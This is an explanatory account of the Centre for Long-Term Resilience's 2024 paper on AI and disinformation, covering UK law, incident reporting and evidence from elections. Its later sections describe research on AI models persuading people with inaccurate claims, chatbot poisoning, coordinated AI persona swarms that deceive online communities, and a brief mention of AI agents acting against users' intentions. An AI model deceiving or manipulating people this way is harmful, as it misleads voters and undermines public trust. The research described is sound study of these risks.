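# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2024 report on the near-term impact of AI on disinformation

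## The report, its author and the UK debate before the 2024 election

*The near-term impact of AI on disinformation* is a policy paper that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published in spring 2024. Its author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, worked on disinformation inside the UK government before joining the think tank. The paper assesses how artificial intelligence changes the threat from disinformation, presents ten findings and makes three recommendations to the UK government.

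The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published the disinformation report between March and May 2024, five weeks to four months before the general election of 4 July. The think tank's *Our Work* page includes the report in a summary of policy work from those months but does not give the day of publication. The report's title and byline also appear in the list of recent posts below Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, another CLTR paper, on how government should collect reports of AI failures and misuse.

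Shaffer Shane had worked on disinformation in government. According to *Tommy Shaffer Shane*, his profile page at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he had led a team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that ran a £10 million programme to develop AI techniques for analysing disinformation that affected national security. He had also assessed the "epistemic risks" of the most advanced AI systems there, meaning risks to people's ability to know what is true, and developed policy responses to them. His doctoral research at King's College London concerns how to monitor AI incidents and act on them. His recent work in the department responsible for AI policy is a reason to expect the paper to be practical, and perhaps also to expect it to take the department's existing role for granted. He has since moved to work on loss of control, the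 risk that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. A job advertisement on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *News* page in September 2026 gave his post as Senior Policy Manager for that area.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), formerly called Alpenglow, works to make the UK and the wider world more resilient to extreme risks, which its *About* page defines as "high impact threats with global reach". Its examples include engineered pandemics, major accidents from AI in critical infrastructure and AI-driven threats to democracies. The founders thought urgent matters constantly drew ministers and officials away from important ones, and they set up CLTR to give government extra help with the important ones. Much of its work is therefore direct advice rather than public campaigning. In the spring of 2024, its staff were also writing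 a brief for DSIT on how AI developers should manage risk, commenting on the Cabinet Office's draft assessments of chronic risks, and meeting Labour representatives to explain how a government might organise risk management.

CLTR's early money came mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants largely on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By June 2022, CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from the fund and $100,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where effort and money do the most good. CLTR counts some of its ideas among its influences, along with private-sector risk management and academic work on global catastrophes. Critics of this network of funders have argued that it draws AI policy towards speculative disasters and away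 from harms that people already suffer. That criticism does not fit disinformation well, because disinformation was already a problem in 2024, but CLTR also treats it as a possible extreme risk. A copy of CLTR's AI page, on Longterm Wiki's *AI* page, mentions severe misuse for disinformation in the same sentence as the development of bioweapons.

The think tank had already written for UK policymakers on AI risk as a whole. In August 2023 it published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* jointly with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The paper sorted risks by whether they arise during design and training, on first deployment, or later, as the technology spreads through society. For each stage it set out things government could do, from finding out more about what developers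 were building to enforcing rules on them. The stages matter for disinformation because a developer can make a model refuse some requests, but much of the harm depends on what people do with the output.

### What the terms mean

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads with intent to deceive, while misinformation is such material spread without that intent. The same forged recording can be disinformation when its maker posts it and misinformation when a voter who believes it sends it to family. This is awkward for lawmakers because criminal offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended, but the effect on the listener is the same either way.

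The first heading covers a wide range. *In 2024, we'll truly find out how robust our democracies are* (Dance, 2024) included both videos edited on a smartphone and vast operations led by foreign states. The larger kind is an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats a disinformation campaign as the type of influence operation that deliberately spreads falsehoods. Other influence operations use true material, such as stolen emails, or sincere-sounding opinions from people who do not exist.

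A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the technique behind modern AI, with "fake". *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, excludes AI-written text from the term. It also separates deepfakes from "cheapfakes", which need only cropping, splicing or ordinary editing software. A count of deepfakes therefore misses any AI-written articles and comments. Cheapfakes deceived people long before generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) became common, so measuring AI's contribution means counting only what it adds to them.

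### Why the subject was urgent

Specialists expected trouble from generative AI before the public was widely using it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) grew partly out of a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It considered the prospect of covert campaigns that would be highly scalable and "perhaps even highly persuasive", though the researchers called their task inherently speculative. By July 2023, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT, according to polling cited in *Generative AI and Disinformation* (2023), a white paper from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers. The white paper also notes that anyone could make AI images or videos for free, or for tens or hundreds of dollars a month, whereas the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake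 American accounts during the 2016 presidential election, had a budget of $1.25 million a month.

The comparison is striking, but it overstates the advantage of the new tools. The Russian budget paid for staff, accounts and promotion as well as for making posts, and a cheap image generator replaces only the work of making posts. An operator still has to get the images in front of voters.

The other fear was personalised disinformation. Gizmodo's *AI Could Generate Bespoke, Personalized Disinformation Campaigns* described a report from around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in November 2023. The report predicted that AI systems would write messages for individuals instead of large groups, and would learn from millions of conversations which approaches worked. Nobody had yet observed such a campaign.

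Actual cases appeared in the autumn of 2023, and the best known were audio recordings. In Slovakia, two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September, a recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both denounced it as fake. It spread during the legally required quiet period before polling, when media and politicians had little room to respond, and Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's by about 18% to 23%. A month earlier, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, had told *The Economist* that there was still "not one convincing case" of a deepfake making any difference in politics. Lungo's *Artificial intelligence and democracy* suggests that Slovakia may have been the first. The timing makes this plausible, but nobody measured how many votes the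 recording changed, and Fico's party had led many of the polls before it appeared, so the result alone is weak evidence.

The British case came on 8 October 2023, the first day of the Labour Party's annual conference, when an account on X posted audio in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to swear at his staff. The clip drew more than a million plays. Conservative MPs told people to ignore it, and it faded quickly. Tom Barton, who runs Polis Analysis, a company that works on misinformation, used the episode in *The next frontier in the fight against disinformation* to call for governments to legislate. The clip is weak evidence of damage, but it showed that one anonymous account could put a convincing imitation of the likely next prime minister in front of a large audience when the law required a general election by January 2025.

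A month later, in the days before Armistice Day, a fake audio clip posed a more direct risk of harm. In it, the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, appeared to belittle Remembrance commemorations and to want a pro-Palestinian march to take precedence over them. Khan later said the clip had nearly led to serious disorder. The Metropolitan Police reviewed it and concluded that it was not a criminal offence.

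By January 2024, officials in many places shared this worry. The World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. The ranking comes from a survey of experts and leaders, so it reflects their fears rather than measured harm. Shaffer Shane likewise opened the paper by calling it "rightly concerning" that AI-enabled disinformation might be among the greatest global risks. The year's elections added to the concern. About 4 billion people in more than 60 countries could vote in 2024, according to *AI disinformation* in The Strategist, the journal of an Australian defence think tank.

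Some assessments were less alarmed even before the British vote. In May 2024 CETaS found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, and no clear evidence that it had changed a result, according to TechInformed. CETaS researchers worried more about the slow degradation of public debate and the harassment of candidates. That December, in *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*, Chadwick and Jennings (2024) attributed the early talk of "first deepfake elections" to the hype that greets any new technology, though they did not think the threat had gone away.

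### UK institutions and law in early 2024

No single UK body was in charge of disinformation, but DSIT came closest. The government created the department in 2023 and, according to RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, announced its abolition in 2026. In early 2024 DSIT was responsible for policy on AI and online safety, and it housed the National Security Online Information Team, known until late 2023 as the Counter Disinformation Unit. The team watched for narratives that threatened national security or public safety and could flag posts to platforms, which then decided whether their own rules required removal. Civil liberties groups had attacked the unit for keeping records of lawful criticism of the government by journalists and MPs, and that history limited how far ministers could openly expand it.

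Other public bodies had related responsibilities. The Home Office's security minister chaired the Defending Democracy Taskforce, which brought departments and intelligence agencies together on threats to elections. The Foreign Office dealt with hostile states' campaigns abroad. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advised parties and candidates on security. In November 2023 it had warned that deepfake campaigns were likely to become more advanced before the coming election. The Electoral Commission supervised campaign spending and the new rule that online political adverts must name whoever paid for them, but it had no power over whether the adverts were true.

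Parliament had just passed two laws that bore on the problem. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, in force from 20 December 2023, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. For a case about disinformation, prosecutors would need to establish roughly the following:

- the accused made a misrepresentation, which can include a false identity or a misleading presentation of true facts;
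- the accused intended it to have an effect the Act lists, such as interfering with how people take part in British politics, or was reckless about that;
- the accused acted for a foreign power, or intended to benefit one.

The last condition is the hardest to prove in practice because covert operations are designed to hide their sponsors. A British citizen who forges a recording of a party leader on their own initiative falls outside the offence. Wheatley (2025), in *Election Interference*, argues that state cyber operations that use AI-generated disinformation to influence another country are generally unlawful under international law's rule against intervention. That gives a government grounds for protest or sanctions, but only if it can trace the operation to a state.

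The main duties in the Online Safety Act 2023 fall on social media and search companies, which must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on their services under the supervision of Ofcom, the communications regulator. Foreign interference is one of the priority offences that companies must look for. The Act also created an offence of false communications, in force from 31 January 2024. A person commits it if, without a reasonable excuse, they send a message they know to be false and intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to those likely to see it.

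This offence would not cover someone who fakes a politician's voice to win votes without intending psychological or physical harm, or someone who shares the fake believing it is real. An older offence, in the Representation of the People Act 1983, covers false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but not lies about policy or how an election works. Ministers had earlier planned to make the largest platforms address material that was lawful but harmful to adults, but dropped the idea in November 2022 after objections that it would lead to censorship. The remaining measures on lawful falsehoods were limited to requiring the largest platforms to apply their own terms of service consistently, and requiring Ofcom to promote media literacy and set up an advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation.

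Britain's main online safety law had passed by the time of the 2024 election, but most of it, including the stronger duties, was not yet in force. Ofcom was still consulting on the codes of practice that companies would have to follow, and the illegal-content duties did not take effect until 2025.

Full Fact (2024), a fact-checking charity, urged the next government to amend the Act or bring in new legislation. DSIT answered, in Computer Weekly, that the Act "has been designed to be tech-neutral and future-proofed". This was a fair description of the drafting, since an illegal post is illegal whether a person or a model made it. But it did not answer the objection, because most political falsehood is lawful, and a law that treats AI-made and human-made content alike leaves both alone when they break no other rule.

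## What the report found and recommended

The report's ten findings, three recommendations, method and position on labelling AI-made material are missing here because the full text was not available for this account. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, from the same year, makes proposals on how the government finds out about misuse of AI, including disinformation campaigns.

### The case for incident reporting

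Incident reporting means collecting and investigating reports of failures and misuse so that authorities can respond and learn from them. Aviation and medicine have relied on it for decades. British airlines must report dangerous occurrences to the Civil Aviation Authority, and a separate body investigates serious accidents to prevent similar ones, without assigning blame. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. A single report proves little, but a cluster of similar ones may lead the regulator to change its advice.

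AI had no equivalent in the UK, which Shaffer Shane called "a concerning gap". He pointed out that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI systems since 2014. The figure supports the claim that AI often fails in use, but it includes only incidents that journalists noticed and doesn't show how many were serious.

The gap mattered more because ministers had left most AI regulation to existing regulators, each covering its own sector, so all of them could miss a problem that crossed sectors. Shaffer Shane expected incident reports to help in three ways. Officials could see how AI was causing harm in practice and correct the rules. They could coordinate the response to a major incident and then investigate its causes. The AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, and the Central AI Risk Function, a DSIT team that assessed AI risks, could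 also get early warning of larger harms.

### What DSIT could not see

According to Shaffer Shane, DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of several kinds of incident:

- failures in highly capable general-purpose models, such as discrimination, or AI agents that act against their users' intentions;
- failures in the government's own AI, which could wrongly stop someone's benefits or contribute to a miscarriage of justice;
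- misuse, such as the detected use of AI in a disinformation campaign or in developing a biological weapon;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, whose users may trust them deeply and tell them a great deal.

The report said that misuse of AI might need an urgent response to protect the public. It said that some regulators would collect some incident reports, but that these would probably not capture the new kinds of harm that the most advanced systems might cause.

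DSIT already had a National Security Online Information Team, but that team looked at what people posted. A post rarely shows which model produced it, how the user got past the model's safeguards, or whether the same customer was producing material for other countries too. Often only the developer can answer those questions. At the end of May 2024 OpenAI voluntarily published an account of five covert influence operations that had used its models, but no UK law required it to tell DSIT. Shaffer Shane's complaint that the government might learn of new harms through the news was therefore reasonable, even for disinformation, which the department was already monitoring.

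### The three recommendations

Shaffer Shane proposed these immediate next steps for DSIT:

1. Create a system for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. The department could do this by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to publish details of their algorithmic tools.
2. Commission regulators, and consult experts, to confirm where the most worrying gaps in reporting are. This would also help the department understand who would have to take part and what would induce them to.
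3. Build the capacity within DSIT to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

The first step was the easiest, since the government can instruct its own departments, but it would have revealed almost nothing about disinformation, because the people who run covert campaigns are outside the public sector and do not want to be found. The third step was the most relevant, but its database was to start with whichever gap the consultation showed to be most urgent, and might take in reports from all UK regulators only later. Disinformation would have had to wait if regulators and experts had been more worried about medical AI, for example.

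Incentives to report incidents are weaker for disinformation than for aviation. Airlines and regulators both want to prevent crashes, so airlines have a reason to report near misses. Someone who forges a politician's voice will not report it, so the system has to rely on the victim, the platform or the AI developer. The victim usually knows the least about how the forgery was made. The platform and the developer know more, but reporting it may embarrass them or expose them to new rules. A voluntary scheme would probably get the most reports from companies that already look for misuse.

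### A fake recording two days before a vote

Suppose that two days before an election, an anonymous account posts a fake recording of a parliamentary candidate promising a donor that she will close the local hospital. Within an hour, people are sharing it in local Facebook groups.

The UK government's *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* advises candidates in this position to report the material to the platform and to their party, which can then press the platform to act or take the case to the police. Independent candidates have to approach the platform and the police themselves. The guidance also recommends learning the platforms' reporting procedures in advance, which is sensible when only two days are left.

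Each platform then applies its own rules, and the police consider whether anyone has committed an offence. They may well decide that nobody has, because the recording concerns policy more than the candidate's personal character and there may be no sign that a foreign state was involved. The candidate can deny it, but some voters who hear the recording will never see the denial.

Under the third recommendation, the party or platform could also report the recording to DSIT, if DSIT had the capacity that Shaffer Shane wanted and the scheme covered election deepfakes. Officials would check whether candidates elsewhere had reported similar recordings. If they found six, all apparently made with the same commercial voice-cloning service, they could warn the other parties and ask the service to find the customer responsible and close the account. Without a central record, each candidate might treat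 the recording as a local prank. After the election, investigators could work out how the customer had cloned the voices without consent and tell the relevant regulators.

If there is only one recording, the system helps the candidate much less. Two days is a short time to analyse compressed audio, and the result may be inconclusive. A forger who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer has no account for a company to close. DSIT's ministers also belong to a party that is fighting the election, so if the department announced that a recording damaging to a government candidate was fake, many voters would doubt it, even if it was right. The department would do better to pass technical evidence to the platforms and leave public statements to someone independent.

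Such a database would also need limits on what it stored. DSIT's existing team had already drawn criticism for keeping records of lawful speech, and voters who share the hospital recording in good faith have done nothing wrong. Officials could learn most of what they needed from the file, the tool that made it and the accounts that first spread it, without keeping the names of everyone who shared it.

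## What later elections and experiments showed about the risk

A system for reporting AI misuse is worthwhile only if the misuse does real harm. Before the 2024 elections, some researchers doubted that AI would add much to the harm falsehoods already did. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to predictions that generative AI would make falsehoods more numerous, more convincing and better tailored to each reader, and called these fears "overblown".

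On the quantity of false material, they argued that demand limits how much people consume. Misleading posts are already plentiful and free, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very few of them, while a small group of very active users, often strong partisans who distrust institutions, accounts for most of the consumption. Those users can already find what they want, and a thousand extra AI-written articles would compete for the same limited attention.

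They thought quality would matter little because forgers had used Photoshop for decades, and crude fakes often served them just as well. Better tools also help journalists. Since most people see far more reliable news than falsehood, AI would have to increase the appeal of falsehoods 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before falsehoods gained ground overall. A campaign using tailored messages still has to pay to reach each voter, and language models have no information about individual voters unless someone supplies it. Earlier research on targeted political adverts had found small effects at best.

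The argument is strongest on the volume of disinformation and weaker on a fake recording released two days before a vote, which needs only brief attention to have an effect. The three researchers acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. They set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them falsehoods. Much larger experiments later tested persuasion by conversation.

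### The elections of 2024

In May 2024, CETaS counted AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections, but the 112 included votes still to come that year, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. The share among elections already held was therefore higher than 17%. The CETaS researchers compared candidates' results with the results expected and concluded that the interference had little effect.

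For the British general election, the researchers monitored published reports and investigations of AI use and counted the fakes that had spread widely. They confirmed 16 viral cases, and another 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, Carter reported in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. CETaS wrote in The Strategist that most of the viral fakes in Britain came from ordinary members of the public, and that many of the people behind them said they were joking or trolling.

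Foreign operators were active too, but much of their work was clumsy. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to weaken support for military aid to Ukraine. The operators often left their instructions to the chatbot in the published text. Few people engaged with the articles, although Russian influencers shared some with tens of thousands of followers. Most of the bot accounts that CETaS examined used an older method, posting large numbers of fake comments to make a position look popular.

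In January 2025, Sam Stockwell, who led the research, gave a parliamentary committee two main reasons for the lack of effect. He wrote in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that there was much less misleading AI content than other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message. Both reasons fit the sceptics' account of demand.

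The CETaS year-end review found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US presidential election than in the elections it had studied earlier, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Bot farms imitated American voters, and people used AI-generated content to undermine candidates. DIGIT reported that the researchers again found no measurable effect on the result. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now*, a paper for the Munich Security Conference, likewise judged AI disinformation campaigns less common and less effective than most people had expected. In two of their cases, a fake Biden phone message to American voters and deepfake videos in Taiwan, the deception was quickly exposed.

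### What a count of viral fakes can miss

Finding no measurable effect does not show that there was none. Researchers cannot rerun an election without the fakes, so they have to compare the result with polls and forecasts, which have errors of their own. British polls in 2024 overstated Labour's lead by several points. If a fake had moved one voter in a hundred, the effect would have been too small to detect given that error, but it could have decided a close seat such as Hendon, which Labour won by 15 votes. Labour's national majority, however, was so large that a handful of viral fakes could hardly have produced it.

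A count of viral cases also leaves out recordings that circulate in private groups and text that nobody recognises as AI-written. Precautions may have kept the numbers down too. OpenAI had banned political campaigns from using its tools and blocked images of real people, and Meta required political advertisers to disclose AI use. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quoted experts who gave such measures some of the credit for a quiet year. If they were right, the low numbers are partly a reason to keep the precautions.

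CETaS recorded harm to the people shown in the fakes. Online harassment of politicians rose after fakes of them spread. Some people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, several of whom said they were distressed or sickened. Stockwell warned that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office. This harm does not depend on anyone believing the fake or changing their vote, so researchers cannot detect it by studying election results.

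CETaS also found confusion about what was real, with people online asking whether genuine election material was AI-made. One Reform UK candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, so people wrongly claimed he did not exist, and he received abuse as a result. Exaggerated warnings about deepfakes may have contributed to that rumour. But this evidence comes from comments and individual cases, so it does not show how far trust fell across the electorate or how much of any fall was due to AI.

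Stockwell expected local elections to be more exposed than national ones, because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching. He also pointed to fake recordings announcing polling station closures, which could keep people at home without changing anyone's opinion.

### Persuasion by conversation

Experiments can measure a message's effect on people, which election studies cannot, because researchers randomly assign who sees it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

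Each participant rated their agreement with statements on a British political issue from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and assigned it a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured the effect of the model's arguments as the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

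Conversations with the AI models raised people's ratings of a statement by 9.4 points on average, so someone who would otherwise have rated it at 50 would rate it at about 59. The most persuasive model without extra training, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised ratings by nearly 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI, which implies that the message alone raised ratings by about 7 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

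Personal information added less than half a point, and no method of personalisation added more than one. This supports the sceptics and counts against the fear of personalised disinformation that was common in 2023. Facts mattered more, as models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

Many of those factual claims were inaccurate. The researchers used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that nearly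 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than the reason people were persuaded. In one test, the researchers told a model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than without that instruction. The test was weak, though, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A campaign that chose its lies carefully might be more persuasive.

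The most worrying result for disinformation policy was that a small model anyone can download could be made as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each turn, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies and used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to pick the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. A campaign could therefore match GPT-4o's persuasiveness without using OpenAI's service.

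All of these effects were measured in paid participants. They could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, and most carried on, so they were not staying just for the money. But they had already agreed to give the conversation their attention, and no opposing campaign was arguing with them at the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned how many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot in ordinary life. The experiments also measured opinions on issues such as housing and immigration, which people may hold less firmly than their choice of party.

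A later experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), tested whether AI could change people's actions as well as their stated opinions. Researchers assigned each participant one of eight real British petitions and had a model try to persuade them to sign it. The conversations had a sizeable effect, even though the researchers counted only people who completed every step of signing. But signing a petition takes a few minutes and is a much smaller commitment than changing a vote.

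### The 2025 elections and coordinated personas

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, described uses of AI in that year's campaigns that the earlier CETaS work had treated as minor or as future risks. Criminals used deepfakes in financial scams, and others used AI to try to reduce turnout. More sophisticated fakes took longer to debunk, and some political parties added to the problem by misusing AI themselves. There were also attempts to poison chatbots by planting false material where a model will learn from it, so that the chatbot repeats the falsehood when voters ask it questions. This can mislead voters who never saw the original post, even if the post didn't go viral.

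The Oman Observer's *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025) reported that, according to some officials and experts, AI had begun to affect election results. Its most serious example was Romania, where in December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The article described a Russian influence operation that used AI. But the intelligence reports also described paid influencers and networks of coordinated accounts, and nobody has separated AI's effect from theirs.

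According to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), researchers found little AI content in the Dutch election of October 2025, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political posts. The researchers still considered the election fair. Engagement includes angry replies and mockery, so the figure is better evidence of reach than of persuasion.

Comparing 2025 with 2024 is difficult because, as CIVICUS notes, nobody has comprehensive data on election deepfakes in 2025 and news coverage of them has declined. A count based on news reports could fall even if the number of fakes rose. This is a good reason to keep the kind of official incident records that Shaffer Shane proposed.

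Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, expected the next change to be in how fake accounts work together. Older bot networks repeated one script, which made them easy to spot. In the system they describe, one operator sets a goal for thousands of AI personas, each with its own style, history and posting times. The personas join online communities, learn what members care about and take part in ordinary conversation. They test different messages and share the ones that get a response. Over months, members mistakenly come to think that many others in the community hold the operator's view.

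This would avoid part of the sceptics' argument. If people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it, the personas can influence them without offering any new falsehood. It might also ease the main practical limit on Hackenburg's results, since people who would never open a chatbot to discuss politics may be willing to argue with a stranger in a local Facebook group.

The paper is a forecast, and its strongest historical evidence counts against it. On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to slow, crude human labour that AI can replace. That explains part of the failure, but many of the users who saw the most content may have been committed partisans, and better writing would not by itself reach anyone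 else.

They propose that platforms continuously monitor for signs of coordination and test their detectors against simulated swarms before each election. They also want a UN-backed observatory to keep a public database of verified influence operations. This would do internationally some of what Shaffer Shane wanted DSIT to do in the UK. However, well-disguised personas would be harder to report than a fake recording, because people would not realise they had met one.

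### AI advertising in the 2026 US midterms

American campaigns adopted AI openly and quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated adverts in the 2024 campaigns. By 11 October 2026 it had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, with more than $137 million spent on them, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Total spending for the midterms reached $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the adverts, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

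These figures are probably underestimates, because the Wesleyan Media Project could not identify every advert made with AI and no federal rule required campaigns to disclose its use. The project's staff looked for AI disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, then used estimates of what each advert had cost to run, according to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). More than 70% of the videos found by October did not disclose that they used AI.

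The spending total does not measure disinformation, because it includes adverts that used AI only to replace stock footage of, for example, a handshake, which would not mislead anyone about anything important. Campaigns elsewhere have used AI to make messages from their own candidates, and in Britain in 2024 an independent candidate used a chatbot called AI Steve to collect voters' questions. None of these uses is disinformation unless someone intends to mislead with it.

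An advert for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that Talarico never gave. Viewers would probably take the crayon as mockery, but some could take the speech as real. Talarico called it lying. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, warned that voters may absorb a false claim even when they recognise the AI. Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election. By 22 June, Facebook had already shown another group's AI adverts about Talarico about 1.4 million times, according to PolitiFact.

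Talarico won. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. FiftyPlusOne also reported growing evidence, in *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, that such adverts could backfire on the campaigns that ran them. But the party that bought most of the adverts could have lost for many other reasons, so its defeat is no better a test of their effect than the 2024 British result.

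British campaigns are unlikely to spend on this scale, because the law bans paid political adverts on television and radio and limits party spending. They can still run online adverts with invented speeches, and as Stockwell told Parliament in 2025, the law did not require campaigns to disclose that they had edited an advert with AI.

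## How the report was received and what the UK has done since

The disinformation report seems to have drawn very little public attention. No press coverage, academic citation or ministerial reply has turned up, although MPs or officials may have cited it in committee papers. By contrast, UKAuthority, a news site about public sector technology, covered CLTR's incident-reporting paper from the same year, including its recommendations and its warning about what DSIT could not see.

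The report's timing probably made a government response less likely. Rishi Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024, within weeks of publication, and the ministers who took office in July had no particular reason to answer a paper addressed to their predecessors. CLTR also prefers to advise officials directly, so the lack of a public response does not show that officials ignored the report. The think tank has since given more prominence to other risks. By March 2026, its AI page, as copied by Longterm Wiki, led with papers on loss of control, including one on a prototype "observatory" for detecting worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

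No public evidence links any later British measure to the disinformation report. Where policy has moved in a direction CLTR favoured, this does not show that the report influenced it, since other organisations were asking for many of the same things.

### Who watches for disinformation

The government publishes little about its own monitoring, so a 2025 Full Fact briefing described the arrangements using what ministers and officials had told parliamentary inquiries. The National Security Online Information Team still did the day-to-day monitoring, looking for attempts by foreign states to manipulate online debate, and stepped up its work around elections. Before a major vote, the Joint Election Security Preparedness Unit set up an Election Cell, in which departments, intelligence agencies and the Electoral Commission shared information. The cell has coordinated teams that responded to AI-generated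 disinformation.

This is better suited to a Russian operation than to the fakes CETaS found in 2024, most of which came from ordinary members of the public. A national security team has good reasons to leave a voter's crude joke alone. But someone has to spot domestic fakes that are convincing and not meant as jokes, and it is much less clear who is responsible for that.

Outside researchers could fill some of the gap if they had more of the platforms' data. Nina Jankowicz, who runs the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that investigates disinformation, told the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee in December 2025 that social media companies had restricted access to their data (*Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*). Her researchers had identified one network of fake environmentalists on X partly because its accounts posted snippets of computer code and badly translated Russian.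 A more careful operator would not leave such clues, so researchers would need data that only the platform holds, such as whether hundreds of accounts log in from the same place.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to require platforms to share data with independent researchers. Full Fact (2026) was still asking the government to use the Act to set up a secure data-sharing system open to accredited fact-checkers as well as academics. Until that happens, researchers depend largely on what each company chooses to release.

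### Who responds to an incident

Full Fact found that the institutions responsible for elections, online safety and crisis communication had overlapping or unclear mandates. The reorganisation of government in 2026 has not obviously made this simpler. In June a DSIT minister was still answering questions about AI in the House of Lords. By October, four bodies had put their names to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and a department covering digital policy and culture. The AI minister's speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), came from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Shaffer Shane had assigned all three of his steps on incident reporting to DSIT, so carrying them out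 now would first require deciding which body is responsible for them.

Canada has published a protocol for elections that sets out in advance which bodies do what. During the campaign, a panel of five senior civil servants decides whether an incident threatens a free and fair vote and, if so, arranges for the public to be told. Full Fact has wanted a British version since 2022 and points out that the United States, Australia and New Zealand publish protocols too. In January 2025 a minister said the government had no plans for one because existing processes were enough.

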